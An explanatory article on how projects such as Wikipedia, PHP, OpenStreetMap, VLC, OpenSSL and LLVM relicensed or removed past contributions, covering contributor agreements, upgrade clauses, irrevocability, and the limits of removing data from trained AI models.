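# Removing or relicensing past contributions when the rules on data change

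## Why past contributions become a problem, and what can be done about them

Free software, open maps, online encyclopedias and the datasets behind AI models mostly consist of work that many people contributed under the rules in force at the time. A licence, the terms on which a copyright owner lets others use a work, usually sets those rules. When a project's licence no longer suits it, the law changes or contributors change their minds, whoever runs the project has to decide what to do with the material it already contains.

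In an invented example, 50 walkers spend ten years writing descriptions of 1,000 footpaths for a shared website. Every page carries a Creative Commons licence, one of a family of ready-made licences for texts, pictures and data. This one lets anyone copy and adapt the text as long as they credit the writers, make no commercial use of it and share their adaptations under the same terms. The group that runs the site now wants to move the descriptions into Wikipedia, but the ban on commercial use prevents this. Creative Commons' *Considerations for licensors and licensees* explains that text for a Wikipedia article must come under the Attribution-ShareAlike licence or a compatible one, and Attribution-ShareAlike allows commercial use.

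The group writes to all 50 people. Forty-one say yes, three refuse and six never answer. These nine holdouts (people who refuse a change or can't be reached) wrote 120 of the pages and edited 60 more that others had started. That leaves 820 pages clear and 180 uncleared.

### Who owns a contribution

Whether the group had to ask anyone depends on who owns the text. Copyright normally belongs to the writer from the start, and sending work to a project does not transfer it. *A Qualitative Study on the Adoption of Copyright Assignment Agreements* (Jakob, 2014) describes open source software as the joint work of numerous developers who each keep the copyright in their own part, even though they publish it under a public licence. If the walkers signed nothing else, the website has 50 owners, and the group that runs it has roughly the same rights in a page as any reader. It cannot change the licence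 on the owners' behalf, so relicensing a page with three writers requires permission from all three. Creative Commons' *Things to consider after CC licensing* states that you can never change the legal terms on someone else's licensed work.

The Linux Foundation's *Contributions to Projects* distinguishes a project's outbound licence, under which the public receives the work, from its inbound licence, under which contributors supply it. Later change is hardest when the two are identical, because the project then has no rights to the contributions beyond those the public has. GitHub, the code-hosting site, makes identical licences the default in its terms of service. Anyone who adds material to a repository (a project's store of files) that carries a licence notice licenses the addition on the same terms, unless a separate agreement overrides that. According to *The Licensing Corner*, the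 vast majority of open source projects have no contributor agreement and rely on an implied inbound licence with the same terms as the outbound one.

A contributor agreement is a contract, sometimes just a tick-box before the first contribution, in which contributors keep ownership of their work but give the project a broad and permanent licence to it. The standard wording in *Contributor Agreements*, a chapter of the handbook *Producing Open Source Software*, covers copying, adapting, distributing and sublicensing (passing permission on to others). Depending on its text, an agreement may also let the project relicense everything it has ever received, possibly even on proprietary terms, which makes some contributors wary of signing. A lighter alternative, the Developer Certificate of Origin, only has contributors attest that they have the right to submit the code and intend it to go out under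 the project's own licence. This gives the project a better record of who supplied what and on what terms, but no extra power to change those terms.

Projects differ in their use of contributor agreements. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Contributor Agreements* require a signature from every maintainer and from anyone who makes a large contribution, while a clause in the Apache licence covers small contributions. The software company Red Hat tried contributor agreements in the early 2000s and, according to *Why CLAs aren't good for open source* (2019), has since stopped using them for the projects it maintains, except in one special case at its Fedora project.

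Assignment goes furthest, because the contributor transfers the copyright itself and the project's legal body can then offer new terms on its own. The Free Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the GNU software, asks for assignments on the packages whose copyright it holds. Moglen, in *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors*, gives enforcement as the reason. Under US law only the copyright holder can enforce a licence, and if a work has several authors, success depends on all of them cooperating. Relicensing faces much the same obstacle, and assignment removes it in both cases. But some contributors refuse to assign their copyright, and *Producing Open Source Software* advises projects against requiring it. It adds that a full transfer of copyright is apparently not possible in Germany.

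Each of these documents covers only the rights the signer holds. An employer may own what its staff write on the job, in which case the project has to ask the employer rather than the person named in its records. The Free Software Foundation therefore collects disclaimers from employers where appropriate, and Apache has a company agreement that supplements the individual one.

### Why released copies stay released

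Suppose one of the walkers is annoyed by the Wikipedia plan and wants to take back even the old permission. The site's Creative Commons licence rules this out, because it grants every recipient an "irrevocable" licence. The owner may stop distributing the work or offer it on other terms, but doing so does not end the licence. A user who breaks the conditions loses only their own rights, and regains them automatically by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

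Even when a single owner holds all the copyright, relicensing adds new terms but does not remove the old ones from copies already released. A foundation that held the copyright in every line of a program could start selling it under a restrictive licence, but other developers could take the last free copy and continue from there. When the OpenStreetMap project changed the licence of its volunteer-made world map, the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *We Are Changing The License* (2010) assured contributors that their earlier work would stay available for ever under the old licence.

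Some licences leave more room for dispute about whether permissions can be revoked. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3*, a software licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms, makes its permissions expressly irrevocable as long as users meet the conditions. Version 2, which covers the Linux operating system kernel, does not include the word "irrevocable". In 2018, during a dispute over a new code of conduct for Linux, a few people suggested that unhappy contributors might disrupt the licensing. The Software Freedom Conservancy responded with an analysis by its outside counsel, Pamela Chestek, in *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018).

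Chestek bases the argument on the licence's clauses. Anyone who modifies the program accepts the whole licence. Every later recipient automatically receives a licence from the original owner, and recipients who comply keep it. If a court rejected that reading, Chestek would fall back on promissory estoppel, under which a court enforces a clear promise because others reasonably relied on it and would suffer if the promisor backed out. That describes a business that runs on Linux well, but probably not a hiker who once printed a footpath page.

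Chestek thinks an attempt to revoke a licence and then sue is highly unlikely to succeed, but the Software Freedom Conservancy text acknowledges in a footnote that courts have said little on the subject. Whether a contributor receives anything in return for the licence matters if the licence is to bind as a contract. In the leading case on this question, the contributor argued that it had received something. No court seems to have examined the question in depth in a case where the contributor argued the opposite.

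US law also lets authors terminate a licence or transfer after 35 years, even if its text says "perpetual" or "irrevocable", and they cannot validly sign this right away. The right applies only if the author made the grant in 1978 or later, did not make it by will, and did not create the work for hire (Kernochan Center, *Which Grants May Be Terminated?*). Congress meant to protect authors from bad bargains with powerful publishers. *Shrinking the Commons* (Armstrong, 2010) points out that the same wording may cover the GPL and Creative Commons licences, with "potentially chaotic results", though judges could use existing doctrines to limit the damage. Version 2 of the GPL dates from 1991, so the oldest contributions under it reached the 35-year mark only in 2026. Code that employees wrote as part of their jobs is generally work for hire, so the right does not apply to it. This removes much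 of the risk for commercially developed software, but less for volunteer projects.

### What brings old material into question

The footpath group's problem comes from its own plan. The old licence still works, nobody has broken it, and the group could drop the plan without losing anything it had before. Many relicensing campaigns start this way. In *RFC #3*, Lattner (2017) argued for a new licence for LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. The project wanted explicit protection against patent claims. It also wanted a single licence for all its code, because one part carried a different licence from the rest and developers could not freely move code between the two.

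A project that wants new licence terms has to choose which users and contributors to inconvenience. Mark Kettenis, an OpenBSD developer, replied that the operating system, which had just begun to rely on LLVM's compiler, could not accept the Apache licence on which the proposal was based, because users lose some of their rights if they go to court over a patent. Another participant preferred to keep the old licence and add a contributor agreement to deal with patents, even though not having one made it "really easy" for newcomers to send in a single fix.

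Sometimes contributors want their past work removed because they no longer consent to its use. In 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, agreed to let OpenAI use its archive, and some users tried to delete their old posts in protest. The company suspended their accounts and pointed to terms that license every contribution to it "perpetually and irrevocably", according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*. Its chief executive put the number of protesters in the low hundreds, on a platform of 100 million users. The company had a strong position under copyright law, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

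A law, a ruling or a discovery can also make old material unacceptable, whatever the project and its contributors would prefer. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority barred Meta from training AI models on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day of non-compliance. Discoveries are usually smaller in scale. For example, a project might learn that a walker copied 30 descriptions from a guidebook, which means those pages contain taint, material that the rules do not allow. The irrevocable licence does not help, because it covers only rights that the person granting it had authority to license. The guidebook's publisher never gave permission, so nobody who later used the descriptions had it either.

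### Four responses

The mildest response is grandfathering, which leaves earlier material under the old rule and applies the new one to later contributions. Stack Overflow has done this twice. Its help page *What is the license for the content I post?* lists version 2.5 of a Creative Commons licence for posts from before 8 April 2011, version 3.0 for posts from then until 2 May 2018, and version 4.0 for posts from that date onwards. Nobody had to agree to the changes and no posts were removed, but anyone reusing a post has to look up the date of each revision to know which version applies. Grandfathering would do little for the footpath group, because all 1,000 existing pages would stay outside Wikipedia. It also doesn't satisfy a regulator or publisher who objects to the old material itself.

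The group first asked contributors for permission again, which cleared 820 pages without removing any text. The work depends more on the number of contributors than on the number of pages, and it gets harder over time as people change addresses, lose interest or die. Requests also rarely reach everyone, so the group needs another way to handle the remaining contributions.

The group can delete that remainder. This means removing the 120 pages by holdouts entirely and restoring each of the 60 mixed pages to the last version before a holdout edited it. Restoring a mixed page also removes whatever willing contributors added later. If the site shows past versions of its pages, someone has to hide those too, which is called redaction.

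Alternatively, the group can rewrite the text. Copyright protects how a text expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so a volunteer can walk the path again and describe the same stiles and stream crossings in new words. This keeps the coverage but means doing the work twice, and it is safest if the new writer has not read the old page. Rewriting doesn't help when the objection is to the information itself, as with someone's personal data, because a paraphrase still contains it.

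### Three places where the material lives

All of this is easiest to apply to the working collection, the copy that the project runs and edits, because the project controls it and can change it in an afternoon once it has decided what to do.

Other people also have copies of the collection because they have downloaded it, mirrored it, or made a fork, which is a version they develop independently. If the old licence was valid, they may keep using those copies on the old terms, and the project can only ask them to update. If the material was never lawful to share, the owner has a claim against them, but someone must first find them. Creative Commons doesn't require registration or track who uses its licences, so there is no central list of recipients.

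Past contributions may also be part of products derived from the collection, such as a printed guide, a translation, a program with somebody's library compiled into it, or a trained AI model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the model's predictions match the data more closely. The finished model consists of those weights and contains no list of the items that shaped them, although it may still be able to reproduce some passages, which is called memorisation.

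A contribution can't be removed from a trained model the way a footpath can be dropped from the next edition of a guide. Under terms in force since 27 April 2026, the licence that users give GitHub expressly includes training AI features. It ends when they remove their content, unless other users have forked it. The end of a licence may bar future training on the content, but it doesn't change models already trained on it. The Stack Overflow protesters who tried to delete their answers faced the same problem. ABC News reported that some chatbots had already learned from everything ever posted to the site, so deleting an answer would have removed it for the site's readers without changing those models.

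## Changing everyone's terms through a clause agreed in advance

The footpath group had to write to 50 people because the walkers had never agreed that anyone could change the terms on their behalf. Some projects get that agreement when people contribute, through an upgrade clause that lets a named body or a vote change the licence later.

The best-known form is a few words in a licence notice. An author releases a text under, say, version 1.2 of a licence "or any later version" from the same publisher. When the publisher brings out version 1.3, anyone with a copy may follow that version instead without asking the author, who gave permission in the original notice. If 10,000 authors have used the same notice, the publisher can change what the public may do with all their work by issuing one document. The authors keep their copyright, and users who prefer the old version can stay with it.

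A clause like this allows a change only to terms that the named publisher is willing to write. The clause would not have helped the walkers if later versions of their Creative Commons licence had kept the ban on commercial use. Wikipedia faced a similar obstacle because it wanted to move from one organisation's licence to another's.

### Wikipedia in 2009

Wikipedia chose the GNU Free Documentation License in 2001, before Creative Commons had released any licences. The Free Software Foundation had written the GNU licence for software manuals, and anyone who distributes a copy of even a short encyclopedia article must include the full licence, about five printed pages. The Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence has similar aims but accepts a web link to its text instead. Newer wikis such as Wikitravel and Citizendium had adopted it, and because the two licences were incompatible,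 moving text between those wikis and Wikipedia was unlawful.

Wikipedia's notice offered its text under version 1.2 of the documentation licence or any later version. In December 2007 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the Free Software Foundation to write a later version that would allow the text to move to another licence. *GFDL 1.3 released, will allow Wikimedia migration to Creative Commons license*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports that version 1.3 was released on 3 November 2008. It lets the operator of a website that anybody can edit republish the site's content under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Because Wikipedia's contributors had already agreed to any later version, even text written in 2001 could move to a licence that did not exist at the time.

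The provision set two dates, one of which applied to material first published under the documentation licence somewhere other than a wiki. That material qualified only if someone had added it to the wiki before 1 November 2008. Without a cut-off, a person who wanted a software manual under Creative Commons terms could have pasted it into a wiki and copied it out again under the new licence. The Free Software Foundation called this "gaming the system" and prevented it by choosing a date that had already passed when the licence came out. Erik Möller, then Wikimedia's deputy director, said in a post quoted by The Signpost that the restriction had been a key condition of the deal.

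The permission expired on 1 August 2009. The Free Software Foundation said in its FAQ on the licence that it did not want to create a general right to switch between the two licences. It wanted each wiki to make one decision and keep to it, and it thought nine months was long enough for that.

Phoebe and Ross (2009), in *Community weighs license update*, described the November cut-off as covering everything on a wiki, but the licence applies it only to imported material. Text that volunteers wrote directly on Wikipedia could move even if they wrote it in 2009. Three kinds of material could not:

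- text from non-wiki sources under the documentation licence that arrived on or after 1 November 2008
- imported text with cover texts or "invariant sections" (passages that the documentation licence lets an author declare unchangeable), whenever it arrived
- anything whose owner had licensed it under version 1.2 alone, without the words about later versions

Some photographers had released pictures only under the documentation licence because few newspapers would print its five pages of legal text beside a photograph, so print publishers in effect still had to ask for permission. If such a photographer had accepted later versions of the licence, the move could remove that protection. Möller said Wikimedia would delete any ineligible text added by accident, as it did with other copyright problems.

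The licence left the decision to the site's operator, so Wikimedia did not legally need its contributors' approval. It held a vote anyway, from 12 April to 3 May 2009, open to everyone who had made at least 25 edits to any of its projects before 15 March. *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed* (Phoebe, 2009) reports that of 17,462 certified ballots, 13,242 (75.8%) were in favour, 1,829 (10.5%) were against and 2,391 (13.7%) expressed no opinion. If support had been below 50%, the proposal would have gone back to the community for discussion. Instead it went to Wikimedia's board, which had already backed it and approved it unanimously within a day.

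The 1,829 opponents could not exclude their own eligible text from the relicensing, and people with fewer than 25 edits had no vote on theirs. Even so, a clear majority of the contributors who voted supported the change, and Wikimedia lost almost none of its text.

Much of the argument beforehand was about credit. Some contributors wanted every reused article to list all its authors, while others feared this would discourage reuse. The proposed terms let a reuser give credit by linking to the original article, linking to another compatible copy or listing every author. Wikimedia also kept the documentation licence alongside the new one, so existing users would not have to change anything.

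### PHP in 2026

PHP, a programming language used mainly for websites, had an upgrade clause in each of its two custom licences. One licence covered most of the code, and the other covered the Zend Engine, the part that compiles and runs programs. Ben Ramsey, who led the licence change, became involved in 2020 through a small compliance problem. A company could only use software under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, which had approved version 3.0 of the PHP License but not the nearly identical 3.01.

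The initiative approved version 3.01 that May, but Ramsey had meanwhile noticed larger problems. The initiative had never approved the Zend licence, and neither licence was compatible with the GPL. The PHP License also barred derived products from using the name "PHP", so Linux distributions such as Debian were arguably in breach whenever they patched the program and shipped it under its usual name.

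*PHP License Update* (Ramsey, 2025) proposed replacing PHP's two licences with the three-clause BSD licence, a short and widely used text that permits nearly any use. It proposed doing this by publishing the BSD text as version 4 of the PHP License and version 3 of the Zend Engine License. Clause 5 of the old PHP License allows the PHP Group, ten early developers of the language, to publish new versions, and lets users choose "any subsequent version" for code they already have. Clause 4 of the Zend licence gives Zend Technologies the same power over the engine's licence.

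PHP's contributors had never signed their copyright over to the project, so ordinary relicensing would have meant finding the owners of 30 years of code. Ramsey gave two reasons for not asking them. First, clause 5 gives the PHP Group authority to change the licence without contributors' approval. Second, the change would not affect contributors' rights. Each old licence amounted to the BSD licence plus three conditions about the project's names, acknowledgements and the power to issue new versions. Only the PHP Group or Zend could grant or enforce those conditions, so removing them took nothing from ordinary contributors.

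The second argument is less clear-cut than the first because the clause about endorsements also changed. The old PHP version protects the name "PHP", while the BSD version protects the names of the copyright holder and the contributors. Ramsey argues that the intent is the same, which is plausible but open to dispute. The upgrade clause applies whether or not the two texts are equivalent. TSRM, a thread-safety library in the same repository, has a licence without such a clause. The project left that licence alone because changing it would probably have required the consent of about 70 contributors.

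Even with the clause, Ramsey had to establish who could speak for the PHP Group. Its members had set up a legal body, the PHP Association, in 2000, but the association's bylaws were not public and nobody could say how many members made a quorum. So Ramsey sought approval from all ten members of the Group. *Updating the PHP License (Action Requested)* (Ramsey, 2025) collects the emails in which nine of them agreed between 26 and 30 June 2025. The tenth, Andi Gutmans, had approved in May 2024 through a message from Zeev Suraski, another member.

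On the Free Software Foundation's advice, Ramsey also worked with a lawyer, Pamela Chestek, who had earlier analysed whether contributors could revoke GPL version 2. Zend consented in a letter of 22 February 2026, *Formal Consent to PHP RFC* (Kilian, 2026). The company's general counsel cited clause 4 as the source of Zend's authority and approved removing the three Zend conditions.

After more than six months of discussion, the project then held a vote from 13 March to 4 April 2026, which required a two-thirds majority. Partway through, heise's *PHP team votes on recognized open-source licenses* reported 23 votes in favour and one abstention, from an electorate of about forty. Ramsey (2026) later announced that the proposal had passed unanimously. The clause did not require this vote, but in *PHP License Update* (2026), the call for votes, Ramsey urged past contributors to take part because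 their approval would help settle any legal worries others might have.

Users of PHP 8.5 and earlier may keep following the licences those versions came out under or choose the BSD terms instead, according to the website text in *update website with new license info* (Ramsey, 2026). The new licence is the standard one from PHP 8.6, which Releasebot's *PHP Release Notes* (2026) date to 19 November 2026. Files that contributors supplied under other licences, such as the date library timelib, keep those licences, and the PHP manual stays under a Creative Commons licence.

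The change also affects software outside the project. Many developers of PHP extensions had released their work under the PHP License, which the project used to recommend. Clause 5 lets anyone use those extensions under the new terms too, whether or not their developers followed the discussion.

### OpenStreetMap's clause for future changes

OpenStreetMap had no usable clause for changing contributors' terms when it decided to leave its first licence, which was a poor fit for a database. In December 2009 the OpenStreetMap Foundation asked its members whether to put a new licence to the mappers. Of 270 members, 132 approved, 16 did not and 122 did not vote, according to the Foundation's *About The OpenStreetMap Licence Change*. The vote could not relicense anyone's data, so the project had to ask the mappers themselves, and in 2012 it deleted the contributions it could not clear.

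The Contributor Terms introduced for that campaign contain a clause meant to avoid a repeat. Mappers license their data to the Foundation, which may publish it only as part of a database and only under certain licences. These are the Open Database License together with a companion licence for the database's contents, the old Creative Commons licence, or another free and open licence. The Foundation's members must choose any such other licence by vote, and at least two-thirds of active contributors must then vote to approve it. An active contributor is someone who has edited the map in any three of the last 12 calendar months, keeps a valid email address on their profile and responds within three weeks.

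The definition of an active contributor stops people who don't reply from blocking a change. If all 44 walkers who answered the footpath group had counted as active, 93% of them would have been in favour, and a clause like OpenStreetMap's would have let the group move all 1,000 pages instead of 820. The drawback is that people who have stopped contributing may own large parts of the collection but no longer have a vote.

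### Consent to terms nobody has written yet

During the Wikipedia debate, a reader, Tempshill, commented under Phoebe and Ross's article that the "or later" notice seemed unconscionable and therefore unenforceable, because people who used it were licensing their work under "terms that have not yet been written". Phoebe replied that, as far as they understood, the whole change depended on that clause, which confirms Tempshill's worry more than it answers it.

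One answer is that the power has limits. The documentation licence promises that new versions will be similar in spirit to the old one, and the 2008 provision applied to only one kind of website, allowed a move to only one other licence and lasted nine months. But the Free Software Foundation set the limits on the 2008 provision itself, long after most of the authors had agreed to the licence. When they agreed, they had only the promise about the licence's spirit, and a photographer who relied on the five-page requirement might reasonably say that the change broke that promise.

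A promise to keep the work free gives contributors something more definite. Version 2.02 of the PHP License, from 2000, allowed changes without notice as long as they preserved PHP's "free and open source nature". Clause 5 of version 3.01 omits that condition. Also in 2000, Zend promised the PHP Association that any new licence for its engine would meet the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's list of requirements. Because Zend made that promise to the association, an individual contributor might struggle to enforce it. OpenStreetMap put its promise in the terms that each mapper accepts, which seems better.

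Even then, "free" covers a wide range. The BSD licence and share-alike licences both count as free, but of the two, only BSD lets a company build a closed product from the code. Contributors who chose share-alike to prevent closed products might object strongly to a move to BSD. Keeping the old licence available wouldn't resolve their complaint, because they object to the extra permission.

A vote gives contributors some protection, though it protects the majority's wishes better than an individual's. Wikimedia and PHP both held votes that their clauses did not require, and a less careful publisher could skip the vote. OpenStreetMap's terms require one. A mapper who wants to keep share-alike cannot veto a change alone, but can block it by persuading just over a third of the active contributors who vote to oppose it.

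## Asking every contributor for permission

A project with no upgrade clause and no suitable contributor agreement has to write to every contributor, as the footpath group did. OpenStreetMap did this for its map. VLC, OpenSSL and LLVM did it for software, and the people who ran those campaigns published detailed accounts.

VLC, a media player from the French organisation VideoLAN, was the first of the projects covered here to ask its contributors for permission. Kempf's *How to properly(?) relicense a large open source project* describes moving VLC's engine from the GPL to the Lesser GPL (LGPL), which allows programs under other licences to use the code as a library. The reasons included competition, app stores and a need for more professional developers. VideoLAN had few rights in the code because, under French law, every author had kept their own. Kempf first got permission to relicense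 the core, 80,000 lines by about 150 developers, and then sought it for the playback modules, 300,000 lines by about 300.

OpenSSL, the most widely used open source encryption library, had a home-made licence from the 1990s. *OpenSSL Moves to Apache 2.0 Software License* (Meeker) quotes one clause that required advertisers to credit the project and another that seemed to forbid putting the code under any other licence. The project's managers voted in 2014 to work towards the Apache licence, according to a message quoted in *Copyrights, AUTHORS file, etc* (Hudson, 2018). In March 2017, OpenSSL (2017) announced that it would contact all of its nearly 400 contributors, who had made more than 31,000 commits (recorded changes to the code).

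LLVM's campaign is much larger. After the debate over patent terms, LLVM's developers settled on the Apache licence with an added exception. The LLVM Project's *LLVM relicensing update & call for help* counts about 300,000 older commits containing 32 million lines, from about 2,800 people or email addresses.

OpenSSL and LLVM both began by setting terms for new contributions, so that the amount of old work needing permission would stop growing. OpenSSL started requiring contributor agreements in 2015, and LLVM put all new contributions under the new licence from 19 January 2019.

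### Finding every author

A project's version history shows which account added each change, but that account doesn't always belong to the author. Older systems such as CVS and Subversion recorded only the developer who added the change. If somebody else had sent it in by email, their name might appear in the commit message or nowhere.

Kempf therefore searched VLC's history in several ways. Kempf used Git's "blame" command, which shows who last changed each line, and set it to follow code that developers had copied or moved. Each file's log revealed more people, whose lines were gone but whose ideas might survive in the current version. Kempf also searched the text for the @ sign and words such as "patch" and "original" to find people whom developers had credited only in a commit message. These searches could still miss someone, because VLC had taken code from other players and its log did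 not always credit the author.

OpenSSL's *Removing some code* describes a broader search, in which a script went through every commit and collected anything that looked like an email address. The matches included message identifiers and people mentioned only in passing. The broad search seems safer, because a false match results in one unnecessary email, while missing an author means relicensing their work without asking.

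The developers of MPlayer, an older media player, sometimes forgot to credit an author and corrected the omission in a mailing list reply, so searching the code history would not have been enough to identify every contributor. Togni (2016), in *Relicensing MPlayer or parts of it to LGPL*, warned that a reliable list of contributors would require reading every commit message and those replies.

The next step is to merge entries that belong to the same person, because permission sent from someone's current address should also cover the work they did under an old one. Togni had used at least three email addresses. Kempf thought VLC's list was already free of duplicates, then found developers who had used pseudonyms or changed addresses.

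### Asking employers

Kempf contacted companies when a contributor had used a work address. The companies, which included the BBC and the French telecoms company SFR, all agreed without much trouble. This method is quick, but it misses employees who contributed from a private address.

LLVM asked every contributor which companies might own their commits and whether they agreed to relicense those commits (Beyls, 2021, *LLVM Relicensing November 2021 Update*). Contributors named about 220 companies and other organisations. Someone who had worked for several of them could have part of their code cleared while the rest still needed a former employer's signature.

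LLVM also asked people to sign for themselves even if they were certain that their employer owned everything. Chandler Carruth, who was collecting the agreements, explained that the LLVM Foundation would otherwise often have to verify the claim, which was "very expensive". A list of the commits they might own helped companies most.

Employers were nevertheless slow to agree. The LLVM Project's *August 2022 LLVM relicensing update & further suggestions for help* (2022) reports that in eight months the number of companies and universities yet to agree fell only from 133 to 122, while the number of individuals still to be found fell from 808 to 421.

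### Writing, chasing and keeping records

Kempf emailed VLC's contributors in batches of no more than 30, because processing the replies took so long. Kempf found that, on average, 25% of the messages bounced, 15% got a yes within hours, another 10% got one within days, and the remaining half apparently arrived but got no answer. After a second and third email, about half of the contributors had agreed.

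Few contributors seem to have felt strongly about the licence. Many said they did not mind which one VLC used as long as it was open source, and some gave permission for all their VLC code at once. Others were surprised to be contacted about one small commit. Some of the oldest contributors wanted an explanation first, but a few emails or a call were enough.

Kempf then had to track down the other half. Looking up newer addresses online and fixing VideoLAN's own email aliases resolved many of the bounced emails. For the rest, Kempf first asked older contributors for contact details and searched the web. Kempf also lists Facebook friend requests and asking a person's boss, then some methods labelled "clearly bad", such as going to the person's workplace. These methods are very intrusive when the contribution is a small patch from ten years earlier.

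OpenSSL's website listed every address the script had found, let contributors approve the change online, and showed whom the project was still trying to reach so that others could help. After about three months, 40% had responded and fewer than a dozen had objected. By March 2018, according to OpenSSL's *Seeking Last Group of Contributors* (2018), more than 600 people had replied and over 98% of them had agreed. That is far more than the "nearly 400" cited at the launch, presumably because the script had collected many extra names.

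LLVM could pressure contributors who were still active. In a December 2018 update, quoted in full in Bergström (2018), *Holiday update on LLVM's Relicensing effort*, Carruth warned that anyone not covered by an agreement would lose the ability to commit code in January. People who had committed in the past six months would get a weekly reminder until then. By November 2022 all but a few active contributors had agreed. The threat did not work on people who had left the project years earlier, and LLVM has struggled most with them.

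Each answer also needs a record that will still make sense years later. Kempf asked for digitally signed replies. LLVM uses an online form and signature, but also accepts an email in which the person explicitly agrees, according to the LLVM Foundation's *Long tail of individuals and corporations without a relicensing agreement yet*. The record may need more than a yes or no, because people attach conditions. When mpv, a player based on MPlayer, ran its own campaign, one contributor accepted only LGPL version 3 or later, which left four files on different terms from the rest.

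### Sorting the code that remains

When people refuse or can't be found, the project has to check whether it still uses anything of theirs. OpenSSL published this work for the contributors who had objected by mid-2017. A script found 86 commits that named them. Many were copies of changes made for older releases, which were keeping the old licence anyway, and others were obvious false matches. Setting these aside left 43, and developers read every one:

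- 16 changed settings for the OpenBSD operating system that OpenSSL had since completely rewritten
- nine only mentioned the person in a comment
- seven were too small for copyright, such as a corrected typo
- one was another false match

That left ten commits, about one in nine of those the script had found. Two concerned a component called the CryptoDev engine, which OpenSSL removed and expected to replace soon. OpenSSL deleted the code from the other eight, none of it particularly complex, and asked volunteers to write new versions. It pointed them to the change that removed the old code, where they could read the original, which makes it harder to show that a replacement is independent.

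Kempf asked similar questions about VLC, and how much each feature mattered. Some code could be removed. Kempf rewrote other parts or moved them into separate files, and left some modules under the GPL. By the end, the campaign had collected 230 agreements. In Kempf's rough count, modules with about 230,000 lines were then under the LGPL, and modules with about 150,000 lines were not.

LLVM did not need permission for commits that dealt only with Microblaze and PIC16, because its developers had already removed support for those two kinds of processor. A script also looked for commits whose lines no longer appeared in the current code. It flagged about 5% of the uncleared commits, though someone still had to check those by hand.

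All of these projects had to decide when a change is too small for copyright. The law requires some originality but sets no minimum number of lines. In May 2022 the LLVM Foundation's board decided to assume that contributions of ten lines or fewer are not protected, a convention it borrowed from projects with contributor agreements. OpenSSL treated one-line patches as free of copyright, along with code that could be written in only one way. Kempf held that VLC had to ask permission even for minimal changes.

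The ten-line rule is convenient, but it measures length rather than originality. Ten lines can contain a clever algorithm. A much longer commit may do nothing original, so LLVM also exempted one that only removed full stops from the ends of sentences. Someone who sent in 50 small patches might have a better claim than the rule allows for. Still, if the rule is wrong about one patch, a developer can usually replace ten lines in an afternoon.

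### Why the last few per cent take so long

In the footpath example, 82% of the walkers agreed and 82% of the pages were clear. Contributions are spread much less evenly in real projects. VLC's 32 most active contributors made over 91% of its commits, so Kempf could get 32 agreements covering nearly all the recorded work and still have hundreds of people to find.

The same gap appears in the other two campaigns:

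| Campaign and date | People still missing | Work still uncleared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, March 2018 | about 24, or 4% | 59 of 32,300 commits, or 0.2% |
| LLVM, late 2021 | 808, or 29% | 6% of lines |
| LLVM, August 2022 | 421, or 15% | 2% of lines |

The percentages of people are approximate. Those for OpenSSL are based on the "couple-dozen" missing people and the 600 who had replied, and those for LLVM are based on 2,800 addresses, some of which belong to the same person. But the gap is too large to result from these approximations alone. Carruth's 2018 figures already showed a smaller gap. Agreements covered 73% of the people who had committed in the previous six months and 80% of their commits. Over the previous two years, the figures were 63% and 74%.

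LLVM's team widened the gap by approaching the biggest contributors first. This made sense because finding someone takes about the same work whether they wrote 50 lines or 50,000. In late 2021 the cleared code averaged roughly 15,000 lines per cleared address, while the uncleared code averaged about 2,400 lines per missing contributor. Each further agreement would therefore clear about a sixth as much code as an earlier one, and the remaining contributors were harder to find. At OpenSSL the average missing contributor had added only 100 lines.

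At that point it may take less work to replace someone's code, by hand or with AI, than to keep looking for them. LLVM's figures suggest that it reached a similar conclusion. Between late 2021 and August 2022 the uncleared share fell from 6% to 2%, partly because more people signed and partly because LLVM adopted the ten-line rule and stopped counting code that had been removed. The 98% therefore includes work that LLVM decided did not need permission.

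Progress then slowed. LLVM had planned to remove the old licence in the second half of 2022. That November, LLVM Foundation's *Updates* (2022) reported that 98% of the old code had been relicensed and that a plan for the rest was still needed. The 98% appears to be the latest exact figure. LLVM Foundation's *Community Health & Infrastructure*, as it stood in June 2026, says only that "well over 90%" is covered and that work on the rest continues. LLVM Foundation's *Updates* (2026), its April report to developers, does not mention relicensing.

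By those dates, LLVM took less than four years to get from its first 500 agreements to 98%, then spent nearly four more without finishing the last 2%. LLVM originally planned to relicense 100% of the code and to rewrite or remove whatever was left. The LLVM Foundation's *2024 04 05 Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that the board later considered 100% unlikely and proposed to declare success once it had the "vast majority".

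LLVM completed one step of its relicensing on 1 June 2024, when it stopped requiring contributors to offer new code under the old licence as well as the new one. This requirement, in place since 2019, had kept out useful code from other projects that was available only under the new terms, such as Microsoft's version of the C++ standard library. Beyls (2024) had announced the change in *Relicensing next step*. It simplified new contributions but did not clear any earlier ones for relicensing.

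LLVM can keep code that has not been relicensed more easily than VLC could. LLVM's old licence is permissive, so anyone can distribute old and new code together by following both sets of terms, though the old code lacks the new licence's clearer patent terms. In VLC, a GPL file compiled into the engine would have kept the whole engine under the GPL, so Kempf had to delete or separate such files.

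### Whether silence counts as agreement

In March 2017, OpenSSL told contributors by email that if they did not reply, "we will assume that you have no objection". Readers of LWN's *Relicensing OpenSSL* (2017) discussed this line at length. Kempf, by contrast, had not relicensed code from people who did not respond, and LLVM asks for explicit agreement.

In *License change agreement*, a discussion on OpenSSL's mailing list, Otto Moerbeek argued that the relicensing plan was illegal. By default, copyright doesn't let others change the terms, so code has to stay under the old licence or be removed unless its author explicitly agrees to the change. Moerbeek argued that a majority can't decide for an author, and knew of no country where silence would count as consent. Moerbeek also called the plan "definitely immoral", because copyright law exists to protect authors from such practices.

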